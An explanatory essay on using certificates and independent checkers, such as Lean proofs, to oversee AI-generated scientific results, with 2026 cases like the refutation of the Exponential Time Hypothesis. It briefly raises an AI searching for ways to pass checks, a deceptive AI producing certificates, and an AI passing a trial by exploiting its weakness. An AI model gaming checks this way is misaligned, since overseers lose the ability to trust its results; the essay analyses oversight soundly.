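# Built-in certificates as a model for overseeing AI-generated scientific results

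## What a certificate is and why overseers of AI want one

A certificate is extra data that comes with a result and lets anyone confirm a claim about the result without trusting whoever produced it. Someone who says that 8,633 is not a prime number can add that 89 × 97 = 8,633, which the listener can check by multiplying. Computer scientists developed the idea to guard against bugs in their own programs. People who oversee artificial intelligence are now interested in it because AI systems produce scientific results faster than people can review them, and the systems' wrong results can look as plausible as right ones.

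arXiv, the repository where many scientists post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the figure for September 2024. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, names AI tools as one cause of the growth and announces a limit on submissions per person, starting at two papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by taking turns as submitter. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*. Some journals reject papers unread because they have no capacity to review them, as in the letter reproduced by Turner (2026) in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*.

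The shortage of reviewers predates AI. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites industry data showing that reviewers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, and an older study of ecology journals found a similar decline well before chatbots were in common use. AI has made first impressions of a paper less reliable. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, and Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that this effort served as a rough filter. Polished writing may now even be a sign of weaker work. Achim notes that among manuscripts written with the help of language models, more sophisticated prose goes with less success in later publication, the opposite of the pattern in human writing.

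The errors are hard to spot on a quick reading. *FARS* (2026), which presents an automated system that wrote 166 papers, asked reviewers to look for proofs that read fluently but rest on unstated assumptions or circular reasoning. *Science or Slop?* (2026), which pairs 390 AI-generated papers with human ones on the same problems, describes papers whose claims, citations and evidence each look fine even though the links between them fail.

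Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI work that people could not do, or could not fully review, themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as training AI models well with limited human supervision. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, emphasized that the systems may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. AI-generated science raises both difficulties.

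The usual proposals for overseeing AI still need a person or a trained model to decide whether the work is good. A certificate replaces that decision, for the one claim it covers, with a computation that anyone can repeat. In debate, one of the usual proposals, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Recursive reward modelling gives parts of the judging to trained evaluator models but ultimately relies on human judgement, and process reward models score each step of the reasoning. The evidence for debate is mostly theoretical, while that for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and code. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, but Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The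 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warn that human operators may struggle to verify that arrangement too.

### Certifying algorithms

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user usually cannot tell whether a bug has corrupted y. *Certifying Algorithms*, a survey by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), describes algorithms that return y together with a certificate w, also called a witness. A separate program, the checker, reads x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct output for x.

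For example, a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers might be given 943 and 697 and return 41 as the largest number that divides both. Its certificate is the pair 3 and −4. The checker confirms that 41 divides 943 (23 times) and 697 (17 times), and that 3 × 943 − 4 × 697 = 2,829 − 2,788 = 41.

To see why this is enough, let m and n be the two input numbers, g the output, and a and b the certificate, so that am + bn = g. Any number that divides both m and n also divides am + bn, which equals g, so no common divisor can be larger than g. Since g is a common divisor, it is the greatest. Euclid's method of repeated division finds g, and an extended version also finds a and b.

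Yes-or-no questions can need a different certificate for each answer. For example, a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and the question might be whether every point can be coloured red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. A conventional program returns only "yes" or "no", and McConnell and colleagues doubt that this gives the user any real information. A certifying program that answers "yes" also supplies the colouring, and the checker tests it on each line. If the answer is "no", the program supplies an odd cycle, which is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Around a loop of five points, the colours would have to run red, green, red, green, red, which puts the red fifth point next to the red first point.

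One procedure finds both kinds of certificate. In a connected graph, the program colours a starting point red, its neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, recording which neighbour gave each point its colour. If a line joins two points of the same colour, the program traces both points back to the start. The two trails are both even in length or both odd, so their total length is even, and adding that line makes an odd loop.

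### One-sided bounds and enclosures

In the divisor example, the divisions show that the greatest common divisor is at least 41, and the equation shows that it is at most 41. Each fact alone is a one-sided bound, a guarantee that the true value is no lower, or no higher, than a stated number. Suppose a faulty program returned 82, with 6 and −8 as its certificate. The equation 6 × 943 − 8 × 697 = 82 would hold, and it would correctly show that the answer is at most 82. But 82 divides neither number, so the checker would reject it.

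A lower and an upper bound that together trap the true value form an enclosure. If they meet, the value is exact. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, illustrate this with a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as possible among its clients, each of whom can go on only one. In graph terms the service wants a maximum matching: the largest set of lines in which no two share an endpoint. A matching of five lines shows that the maximum is at least five. To show that it is no more than five, the program labels each point with a whole number, so that every line in the graph either touches a point labelled 1 or joins two points that share a label of 2 or higher. Write nᵢ for the number of points with label i. Then no matching can contain more than

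n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

lines, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, because each line in a matching uses up either a point labelled 1 or two points with the same higher label. When this total equals the size of the matching in hand, nobody can do better. Jack Edmonds proved in 1965 that suitable labels always exist for a maximum matching. That proof is hard, and a user who wants only to check an answer can ignore it.

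Scientific results often bound a quantity from only one side. For example, the variational energy of a trial quantum state, meaning its average energy, can never be lower than the model's true lowest energy. It therefore gives an upper bound on the lowest energy but no lower bound.

### Soundness, and why a checker can be simple

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. A sound checker can still reject a true claim, for example when a correct answer comes with a garbled certificate. The user then loses a good result but is not misled.

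The producer has to search for an answer, while the checker only has to confirm it, so the checker can be a much shorter and simpler program. McConnell and colleagues point out that the method producing y may therefore be "beyond the competence of the user to understand". They were writing about complicated graph algorithms, but this is also why certificates appeal to overseers of AI. They do ask that the user understand why w proves the claim, which is a modest kind of understanding. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) distinguishes findings that someone has verified from findings that people can explain and build on, and a certificate by itself provides only verification.

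Short checkers can still be wrong. Alkassar and colleagues found that a published checker for maximum matchings did not test whether the proposed lines form a matching. For example, if three points in a row are joined by two lines, both lines touch the middle point, so the largest matching has one line. But a program could propose both lines and label the middle point and one end point 1 and the other end point 0. The labels obey the rule and the formula gives 2, which equals the number of proposed lines, so the incomplete checker accepts a false answer. Alkassar and colleagues repaired the checker and then proved it correct with formal verification tools. Such a proof is still infeasible for many of the programs that produce the answers.

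Proof assistants such as Lean divide the work the same way across mathematics. The formal proof is the certificate, and a small core program checks every step. Cook observes in *Automation and Validation* that an AI's faulty proof would have to exploit an unknown bug in that core for a false theorem to get through. He thinks it much more likely that the user has asked for a proof of the wrong statement.

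The idea developed mostly because programmers came to distrust their own code. Al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra already gave a partial check on multiplication. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan began a theory of program checking around 1989, in which the checker calls the suspect program repeatedly and catches a wrong answer with high probability. The programs being checked mostly supplied no extra data to help. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher turned to certificates after an embarrassing bug in their software library LEDA, which included a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn with no lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the test had classed as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The algorithm was correct, but its implementation had a bug that took them some days to find. They then made it a principle that a program should justify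 its answers in a way the user can easily check.

By 2010, McConnell and colleagues had counted more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also proved that any deterministic program can be made certifying in a weak sense with little loss of speed, provided someone already has a formal proof that the program is correct. Because it requires that proof, the theorem is little help with a neural network. Natural certificates still take ingenuity to find. For example, fast algorithms for testing whether a graph stays connected after losing any two points had existed since the 1970s, but the best certifying ones the team knew of were markedly slower.

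### Four grades of assurance

The pair 3 and −4 is an *unconditional certificate*, which means that if the arithmetic checks out, the claim is true. Some of what scientists use to vouch for a result is weaker than this.

A *conditional certificate* is valid only if certain stated assumptions hold, and the checker does not establish that they do. For example, binary search looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. It can show that 50 is missing by finding 47 and 53 next to each other, but this proves nothing if the list is out of order. Confirming the order would require reading the whole list, which binary search is meant to avoid. The assumptions can matter more than the proof. Cook once examined formally verified collision-avoidance software whose guarantee assumed that objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, conditions in which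 hardly anyone would need the software.

A *statistical certificate* guarantees a result with a stated probability under stated sampling assumptions. To test whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B, for example, a checker can draw a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong C passes one test with probability at most one half, and passes twenty independent tests with probability below one in a million. The checker controls the randomness in this test, but often it cannot. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies conformal methods to AI agents. These methods typically use past cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate, which requires new cases to resemble the old ones.

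A *heuristic score* is a number that tends to track correctness but does not guarantee it, such as the rating an AI reviewer gives a paper. Scores can be useful. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a model following a strict self-criticism routine found a subtle flaw in an advanced cryptographic proof. Others can check a flaw once it has been pointed out, but a favourable rating gives them nothing similar to check. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), automated reviews can be coherent and still miss decisive errors in method or award inflated marks.

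There are three broad views of how far certificates can support the oversight of AI systems that do science. The first is that they are the right model, so overseers should check the result, ignore its producer, and treat anything without a certificate as unproven. The second is that they cover too little, because most scientific claims have no certificate, and even a flawless certificate addresses a formal problem that may differ from the scientist's question. The third is that many fields lack certificates, but that these should be built by changing what AI systems must deliver along with their answers. The disagreement is partly about mathematics, specifically how much of what a scientist wants to know can be learned from a bound on an energy, an error or an optimum, and under which assumptions. It also depends on whether checks remain reliable when an AI searches for ways to pass them,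 how well scientists in fields without certificates already judge AI results, and whether a good record on certified results is a reason to trust the same system where no one can check.

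## The case for checking the result and ignoring its producer

In *Certificates in AI: Learn but Verify*, Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2026) use the term "certifiable machine learning" for AI systems that produce a verifiable certificate with each result. A trained system, which may be too complicated for anyone to understand, finds the answer, and a checker confirms it.

*Neural certificates* (Giacobbe, 2025) describes a version of this approach for proving that programs and other systems behave correctly. A neural network learns a certificate from simulated runs of the system. A symbolic method then checks whether the certificate is valid, by reasoning about all possible states instead of trying them one at a time.

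Suppose someone wants proof that a program will eventually stop. The program stores two non-negative whole numbers, x and y. At each step, it lowers y by 1 if y is above zero. If y is zero but x is not, it lowers x by 1 and resets y to 10. It stops when both are zero. A good certificate is the quantity 11x + y. Lowering y reduces this quantity by 1. Lowering x and resetting y also reduces it by 1, because that subtracts 11 and adds 10. Since the quantity falls by 1 at every step and can never go below zero, the program must stop.

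A network trained only on short runs, in which y never reached zero, might propose x + y instead, which also falls at every step of those runs. The symbolic check rejects it because x + y rises by 9 whenever y resets. The checker can find this mistake without any information about the network or its training.

### Why the producer drops out

A sound checker never accepts a false claim, whatever certificate comes with it, so it does not matter whether an honest expert or a deceptive AI wrote the certificate.

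An overseer who relies on a fallible reviewer needs to know something about the producer. Suppose a reviewer passes 95% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones. If half of an AI system's results are correct, then 95% of the results that pass are correct. If only one result in a hundred is correct, the share falls to about 16%, because 5% of the many wrong results still pass. A sound checker passes no wrong results, so the share is 100% for both systems, though the worse system has more of its work rejected.

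McConnell and colleagues argued that only certifying algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. One of their reasons is that programmers normally test a program on inputs whose correct outputs they already know, which leaves out unsolved problems. They can test a certifying program on every input, since the test is whether the checker accepts. Certificates also protect against both mistaken methods and bugs in carrying out sound ones. That matters more for a neural network than for the graph algorithms they had in mind, since nobody wrote down the network's method.

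Checking also need not take more work as producers become more capable. In the problem called 3-SAT, the task is to determine whether a set of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition gives positions for three switches and is met if at least one of those switches is in its given position. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings to try, but checking a proposed setting against 400 conditions takes at most 1,200 lookups. Existing programs solve lists of this size easily, but there are much larger ones that none of them can solve. If a far more capable AI solved one of those, the checker would still need at most three lookups per condition.

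The time needed to check a certificate does depend on its length, and some certificates are enormous. For example, no known kind of certificate is guaranteed to be short when a 3-SAT list has no solution. But a computer does the checking, so a long certificate doesn't take up a reviewer's time.

### The part that people still have to trust

In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a proof assistant. The work took about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unproved step. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the proof is 13 million lines long. It also reports a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the same theorem.

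A sceptic does not have to read those 13 million lines. The theorem fits on one line and states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. The sceptic does have to trust that the Lean file states this theorem, and to trust the axioms, Lean's core program and the computer that ran it.

Much of that trust can rest on further checking. McConnell and colleagues point out that a full proof that a program works would, strictly speaking, have to cover the processor, the operating system and the compiler too. It also needs a programming language whose meaning is precisely defined, which in 2010 ruled out C, C++ and Java. A checker usually has less computing to do than the program it checks, so programmers can write it in a slower language that is easier to reason about, and then prove it correct.

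### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. Under the hypothesis, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems with n variables. Hundreds of papers had used it to argue that other problems are hard too.

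Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that breaks this limit and also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found its core on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million tokens (short chunks of text) of output. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's model found its own algorithm, also on October 16, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

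Both papers give a running time whose main factor is 2 raised to the power

O(n × log log n / √log n),

where O( ) means "at most a constant multiple of". The hypothesis fails if this exponent eventually drops below cn for every c, however small. It does, because log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. The decline is very slow. With logarithms to base 2, the ratio is 1 when n is 2¹⁶ and is still one half when n is 2²⁵⁶.

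OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker result than its paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. That ratio also shrinks to zero, so the hypothesis is false either way. Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem. Both formal proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers give times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent programmer, pointed out this gap on the day of the announcement. By November 6 he had reported machine-checked proofs that bridge it for both labs, though Novaknown notes that some connecting steps are still in prose.

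Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what a paper's readers take it to mean, as Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation. Anthropic used AI models to compare the two, and kept the file containing the statement short so that a person could check it. Szeider checked the Lean statement for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, dated the day after the announcement, and found it to be a correct version of the intended result with the weaker bound. He did this without judging the proof, which is how the work should be divided under the argument for certificates.

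He also worked out how large a problem must be before the algorithm does more than try every setting, which neither Lean nor the paper had covered. For the version that achieves the paper's main bound, the problem needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large, so the algorithm has no practical use, although the theorem is true.

People also had to work out what the refutation means for other problems. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that results derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. For example, the new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Fortnow wrote that "it is safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast," although he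 had not gone through the proof himself.

Understanding the proof has taken longer than accepting its conclusion. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are leading the group for this result, and they asked people not to treat their involvement as certifying it. Other researchers have written simpler proofs, two of which appeared within days. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves.

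### The lattice cryptography results

Anthropic's next large release, on November 30, raised a more practical question about cryptography. It included four papers with Lean proofs, and the most prominent result was a quantum algorithm that exploits extra algebraic structure in some lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers build encryption on lattice problems that seem hard even for quantum computers. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with this extra structure, which makes them more efficient but may also make them easier to attack.

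Cryptographers had to judge whether the standards were still safe. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of an expert panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack falls far short of compromising either standard. At the standards' actual sizes, it needs vastly more computation than known attacks that were already impractical.

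This is because the theorem describes how the cost grows with n, the size of each structured component. For a fixed number of components, the cost grows as n^O(log n). The standards keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components, so they don't grow in the way the theorem describes. The formula also doesn't give a cost at n = 256, because the O allows any constant multiplier in the exponent. A multiplier of 1 gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴ operations, which is within reach of large conventional computers, while a multiplier of 16 gives 2¹⁰²⁴. The panel estimated that the true cost is far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest versions of the standards. Its members used AI models to help make that estimate, and it has no certificate.

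The panel expects the attack to improve but could not say whether it will ever threaten real systems. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they can support. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise told users that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo objects to some press coverage that gave the opposite impression, and adds that a correct formal proof does not establish every claim in the published papers.

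Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no better attack by conventional computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured kind. This is useful, but a failed search comes with no certificate. Its value depends on how thoroughly the model searched and whether the company reported everything, so the producer matters a great deal here. The panel asked AI labs to share what they tried, which systems withstood the attempts, and how much effort they spent on each.

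### What the argument depends on

The case for ignoring the producer holds only if the formal statement is correct, the checker is sound and the producer can supply the certificate. Its defenders can argue that each of these conditions is easier to audit than the result.

A formal statement can contain an obvious error and still pass the checker. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of a theorem named "primes are odd" that assumes the prime equals 4. No prime does, so Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem establishes nothing about primes. A reader can see the assumption in the statement without following the proof. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider gave a verdict on the statement within a day of the announcement, while experts were still working through the argument a month later. Unaided human review can also be slow to find errors. László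 Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two graphs have the same structure had been public for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it.

However, the audit can involve more than one line of text. A statement about running times depends on definitions of the machine, the input and a step, and a mistake in any of these could change its meaning. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists such definitions among the things reviewers had to examine. According to Toledo's own records, the match between Lean's version of the hypothesis and the textbook version "remains a reading, not a theorem".

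The same checker is used for every proof, so any effort spent examining it benefits all of them. If someone finds a bug, the developers can fix it and recheck all the old proofs. A second checker, written independently, would catch a faulty proof that the first one missed, unless it had the same weakness. Human review has no close equivalent, because nobody can correct a referee's blind spot and then rerun all of that referee's past reviews.

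If a producer cannot supply a certificate, its result remains unproven. AI has made certificates for mathematical proofs much easier to obtain. Evaluating new proofs can take years, and Anthropic argues that easy formalisation could reduce this work.

DeMillo doubts that people will do the auditing that remains. He recalls that in the 1980s enthusiasts oversold the formal verification of SIFT, a NASA project, until an independent peer review exposed the gaps. He sees the same danger in treating machine-checked proofs as beyond question and skipping the human debate that makes mathematics reliable. His concern is a good reason to publish formal statements prominently and to name the people who have read them. Neither lab did this when it announced its refutation. His concern is a weaker reason to return to judging results by their producers, because the debate he wants can focus on a short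 statement and its definitions.

Judging by the evidence from 2026, the defenders' reply holds up well in mathematics. But Szeider had an advantage that many scientists would lack. Computer scientists agreed long ago on what counts as a formula, a solution and a running time, so he could compare the Lean statement with an established meaning.

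## The case that certificates cover too little of science

A scientist may want to know why a ceramic conducts electricity without resistance. Someone has to turn that question into mathematics before a checker can verify an answer, and sceptics argue that certificates miss any mistakes made in that translation.

### From a superconductor to a number

Cuprates are copper-oxide ceramics that superconduct (carry current without resistance) at unusually high temperatures. Physicists have argued about why since the 1980s. Three links connect that question to a certified number.

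The *modelling link* runs from the world to a model. Many physicists use the Hubbard model, which reduces the crystal to a flat grid of sites that electrons can occupy. Electrons hop between neighbouring sites with a strength t, and two electrons on the same site raise the energy by U. The simplest version leaves out the oxygen atoms, the vibrations of the crystal and the repulsion between electrons on different sites.

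The *formalisation link* connects the model to a problem a computer can work on. A real crystal has too many sites, so a physicist might choose a grid of 64 sites, fix the number of electrons, set the temperature to absolute zero and ask for the lowest energy. But the lowest energy doesn't show whether the material superconducts. Superconductivity depends on whether pairs of electrons stay coordinated over long distances, and states with nearly equal energies can differ in this respect.

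The *computation link* runs from the formal problem to an answer. It is the only one of the three links that a certificate for the energy covers.

A grid of two sites is small enough to work through by hand. With two electrons of opposite spin, the lowest energy is the smaller solution of

E² − UE − 4t² = 0.

For t = 1 and U = 8, a program returns −0.472 and supplies the other solution of this equation, 8.472, as a certificate. The two solutions must add up to U and multiply to −4t², so the checker confirms that the numbers add up to 8 and, apart from rounding, multiply to −4.

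Suppose a better estimate puts U at 6 for the real material. The lowest energy would then be −0.606, but the old certificate would still pass, because it applies to the equation with U = 8. Numerical studies of larger grids suggest that leaving diagonal electron hops out of the Hubbard model can even change whether it superconducts.

A *formulation error* is a mismatch between the certified formal problem and the original scientific question. It can enter through the modelling link or the formalisation link, and checking the answer will not reveal it.

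### Formulation errors in practice

Spacecraft failures are some of the clearest cases because engineers investigate them in detail. Verification works from a software specification, which *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018) describes as an abstraction removed from the real world. In one of the paper's examples, the Mars Polar Lander, the landing legs most probably triggered a magnetic sensor as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engine too early. A proof that the software stopped the engine whenever it received that signal would have been valid, but the modelling link was wrong because the signal did not always mean that the craft was on the ground.

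Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, cite the 1999 loss of NASA's $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter. Thruster data arrived in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software needed newton-seconds, according to *Mars Missions Failure Report Assortment* (2019). One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the software understated each push by that factor. The orbiter reached Mars too low and entered the atmosphere. A certificate for the trajectory calculation would have passed, because the arithmetic was right for the numbers supplied.

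Cornelio and colleagues conclude that science needs more automated verification. The orbiter's units error supports them, because a program can attach units to every number and reject calculations that mix incompatible units. A program can therefore catch some formulation errors, once somebody has thought to write the check. The Polar Lander is a harder case, since to write the check its engineers would have needed to know how the sensor behaved when the legs unfolded.

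AI systems make formulation errors too. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (2026) reports that Google's AI co-scientist proposed plausible research hypotheses that did not always address the question its users had asked. The paper also describes failures in which an unsound claim is drawn from sound evidence. It gives six illustrative cases but does not estimate how common such failures are.

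### Sciences without agreed axioms

King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that proof settles claims in mathematics, while empirical science has to test its claims by experiment. Cornelio and colleagues give two reasons why training AI systems against a proof assistant such as Lean will not work for science in general. First, the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, and quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are not consistent with each other. Second, translating an informal problem into a formal statement can introduce errors unless a person checks the translation.

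Some of the same researchers helped build AI-Hilbert, which shows how far certificates can extend into physics. The system takes measurements and a list of axioms and searches for a formula that fits both. It returns multipliers that show how the formula follows from the axioms.

For example, let s be the distance an object has fallen from rest, v its speed, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. Two axioms might be v = gt and 2s = vt. The formula 2s = gt² follows from them, and the multipliers t and 1 show why:

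2s − gt² = t × (v − gt) + 1 × (2s − vt).

A checker multiplies out the right-hand side and confirms that it equals the left. If the axioms hold, both brackets are zero, so 2s − gt² is zero too, and nobody has to measure the speed.

This certificate is conditional on its axioms. The formula is wrong for a feather, because air resistance makes v = gt false, but the algebra is still valid. AI-Hilbert can respond to such a conflict between axioms and data because it also fits the data, and when the axioms are faulty or incomplete, it can certify that a formula *approximately* follows from them. An earlier system, AI-Descartes, can compare rival sets of axioms by how well they agree with measurements. In both systems, the evidence against a bad axiom comes from measurements, which a proof cannot replace.

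Physics is a favourable case for certificates because its theories are already mathematical. Cornelio and colleagues point out that theories in biology are less formal and depend more on context, and that clinical research relies on statistical inference from trials and observational studies.

In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) argues for a similar limit on different grounds. Systems that write programs or proofs produce well-supported results because an automatic *evaluator*, such as a proof checker or a software test, can judge each candidate. Complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack an inexpensive, clear, low-noise evaluator. Li concludes that this route to reliable AI science extends only to fields that have one.

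Li also describes "formalization-to-world drift", in which someone applies a checked result to matters that the formal system leaves out. Li proposes stating each supported claim alongside a stronger one that the evidence does not support. For the superconductor, the supported claim might be that the lowest energy of a particular 64-site problem is no higher than a certain number, and the unsupported one that the Hubbard model explains why cuprates superconduct. Li applies the same rule to titles and press releases, because a paper can be accurate in every sentence and still have a title that suggests too much. The framework is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often scientists make this mistake.

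### What human reviewers found in OpenAI's proofs

Even in mathematics, certificates leave work for people. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten AI-generated results, with manuscripts for human readers and formal proofs in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of these results, at least one for each, in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. They had organised the reviewing project and written some of the material, and they state that they are not independent of it. They also warn that 18 documents do not amount to 18 independent reviewers or 18 complete checks.

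No confirmed error in a main result remained. The most serious reservation concerned a proof about Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a problem in geometry. Neither of its two assessments found a mistake, but one recommended major revision because several steps in the manuscript were too compressed to check fully.

The one apparent error was a mistake in the reviewing. In a proof about quantum information, a bar over a symbol marked the probability that an event fails. Software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the symbol appeared to mean the probability that the event succeeds. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. Defenders of certificates can fairly cite this episode, since it was the human review that failed.

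The audit separates three things that a reader might confuse: the theorem in the Lean file, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement advertised in the announcement. As with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, people have to compare the two theorems. They also need to know the earlier literature to judge the achievement. In one case the reviewers thought the proof was very likely correct but wanted the paper to separate its new constructions more clearly from established methods.

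Sienicki and Sienicki expect this framework to need changes outside mathematics, where formal deduction usually cannot settle whether a claim is valid. They have prepared companion projects on three other sciences. In physics, reviewers would have to examine the modelling assumptions and the conditions under which each approximation holds. In chemistry, they would also have to ask how a certified calculation relates to the behaviour of electrons in real molecules. In biology, more depends on whether the theory fits observations and identifies the right mechanism. Most of these questions concern the modelling link, which the Lean proofs do not check.

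### How much the missing links count against certificates

Defenders can reply that human science has the same gaps. Physicists used the Hubbard model long before AI systems did, and it matched real cuprates no more closely when people did the calculations. A certificate leaves the modelling and formalisation links unchanged and removes the errors in the computation link.

How much a certificate helps depends on where the errors are. Let p₁ be the chance that the model suits the question, p₂ the chance that the formal problem captures what the scientist wanted from the model, and p₃ the chance that the computed answer is right. If the three are independent, all three hold with probability p₁p₂p₃. Among results with a valid certificate for the answer, that probability is p₁p₂.

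If an AI system works on well-formulated problems but calculates badly, with p₁ and p₂ at 0.9 and p₃ at 0.2, certificates raise the chance that a result is sound from 16% to 81%. If the model is doubtful but the calculation is reliable, with p₁ at 0.3 and p₂ and p₃ at 0.9, certificates raise that chance only from 24% to 27%.

A certificate also narrows what experts have to review. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) argues that establishing scientific results still requires expert review, and that automated verifiers should reduce the time experts spend on invalid candidates without rejecting valid ones. A checker that rejects wrong calculations does this. A physicist reviewing a certified energy can skip the computation and ask whether 64 sites are enough and whether the model should include diagonal hopping.

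The comparison with human science is weaker when the AI also chooses the problem. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* notes that autonomous agents can choose methods, modify code and interpret the evidence they produce. If such a system proposed a thousand models of a superconductor, each with a certified energy, the certificates would spare experts the calculations, but the experts might still not have time to judge all the models.

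### Certified but not understood

Even if certificates covered all three links, a result could be true of the world without anyone understanding it. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature*, warned of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less".

The mathematician Terence Tao took up this concern in a public lecture at Caltech in October 2026. In his slides, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he observes that proofs are unusual in being objectively verifiable without experiment, which helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. He regards solving problems as a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. The proxy was fairly accurate while proofs were scarce, but AI has made them abundant. According to his announcement of the lecture, one of those goals is using mathematical understanding to align applications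 of mathematics with the real world.

Tao also posed a thought experiment, which Hullman (2026) recounts in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*. An AI produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval, but no human understands how the AI found it. Tao asked whether people would be comfortable taking it. Critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it.

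Hullman, a computer scientist, thinks defenders of understanding lose this argument if they present understanding as a state of mind, because it then looks optional next to a cure. She is more concerned with what happens when something goes wrong. The AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. And if a claim fails, someone should be able to explain what it rested on and respond to the challenge. Authors who do not understand their own paper cannot do this.

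A weakness in a trial can be a formulation error. For example, a trial might measure whether tumours shrink, but a treatment could shrink them without lengthening anyone's life. A researcher who understood how the treatment worked would be more likely to notice this in advance.

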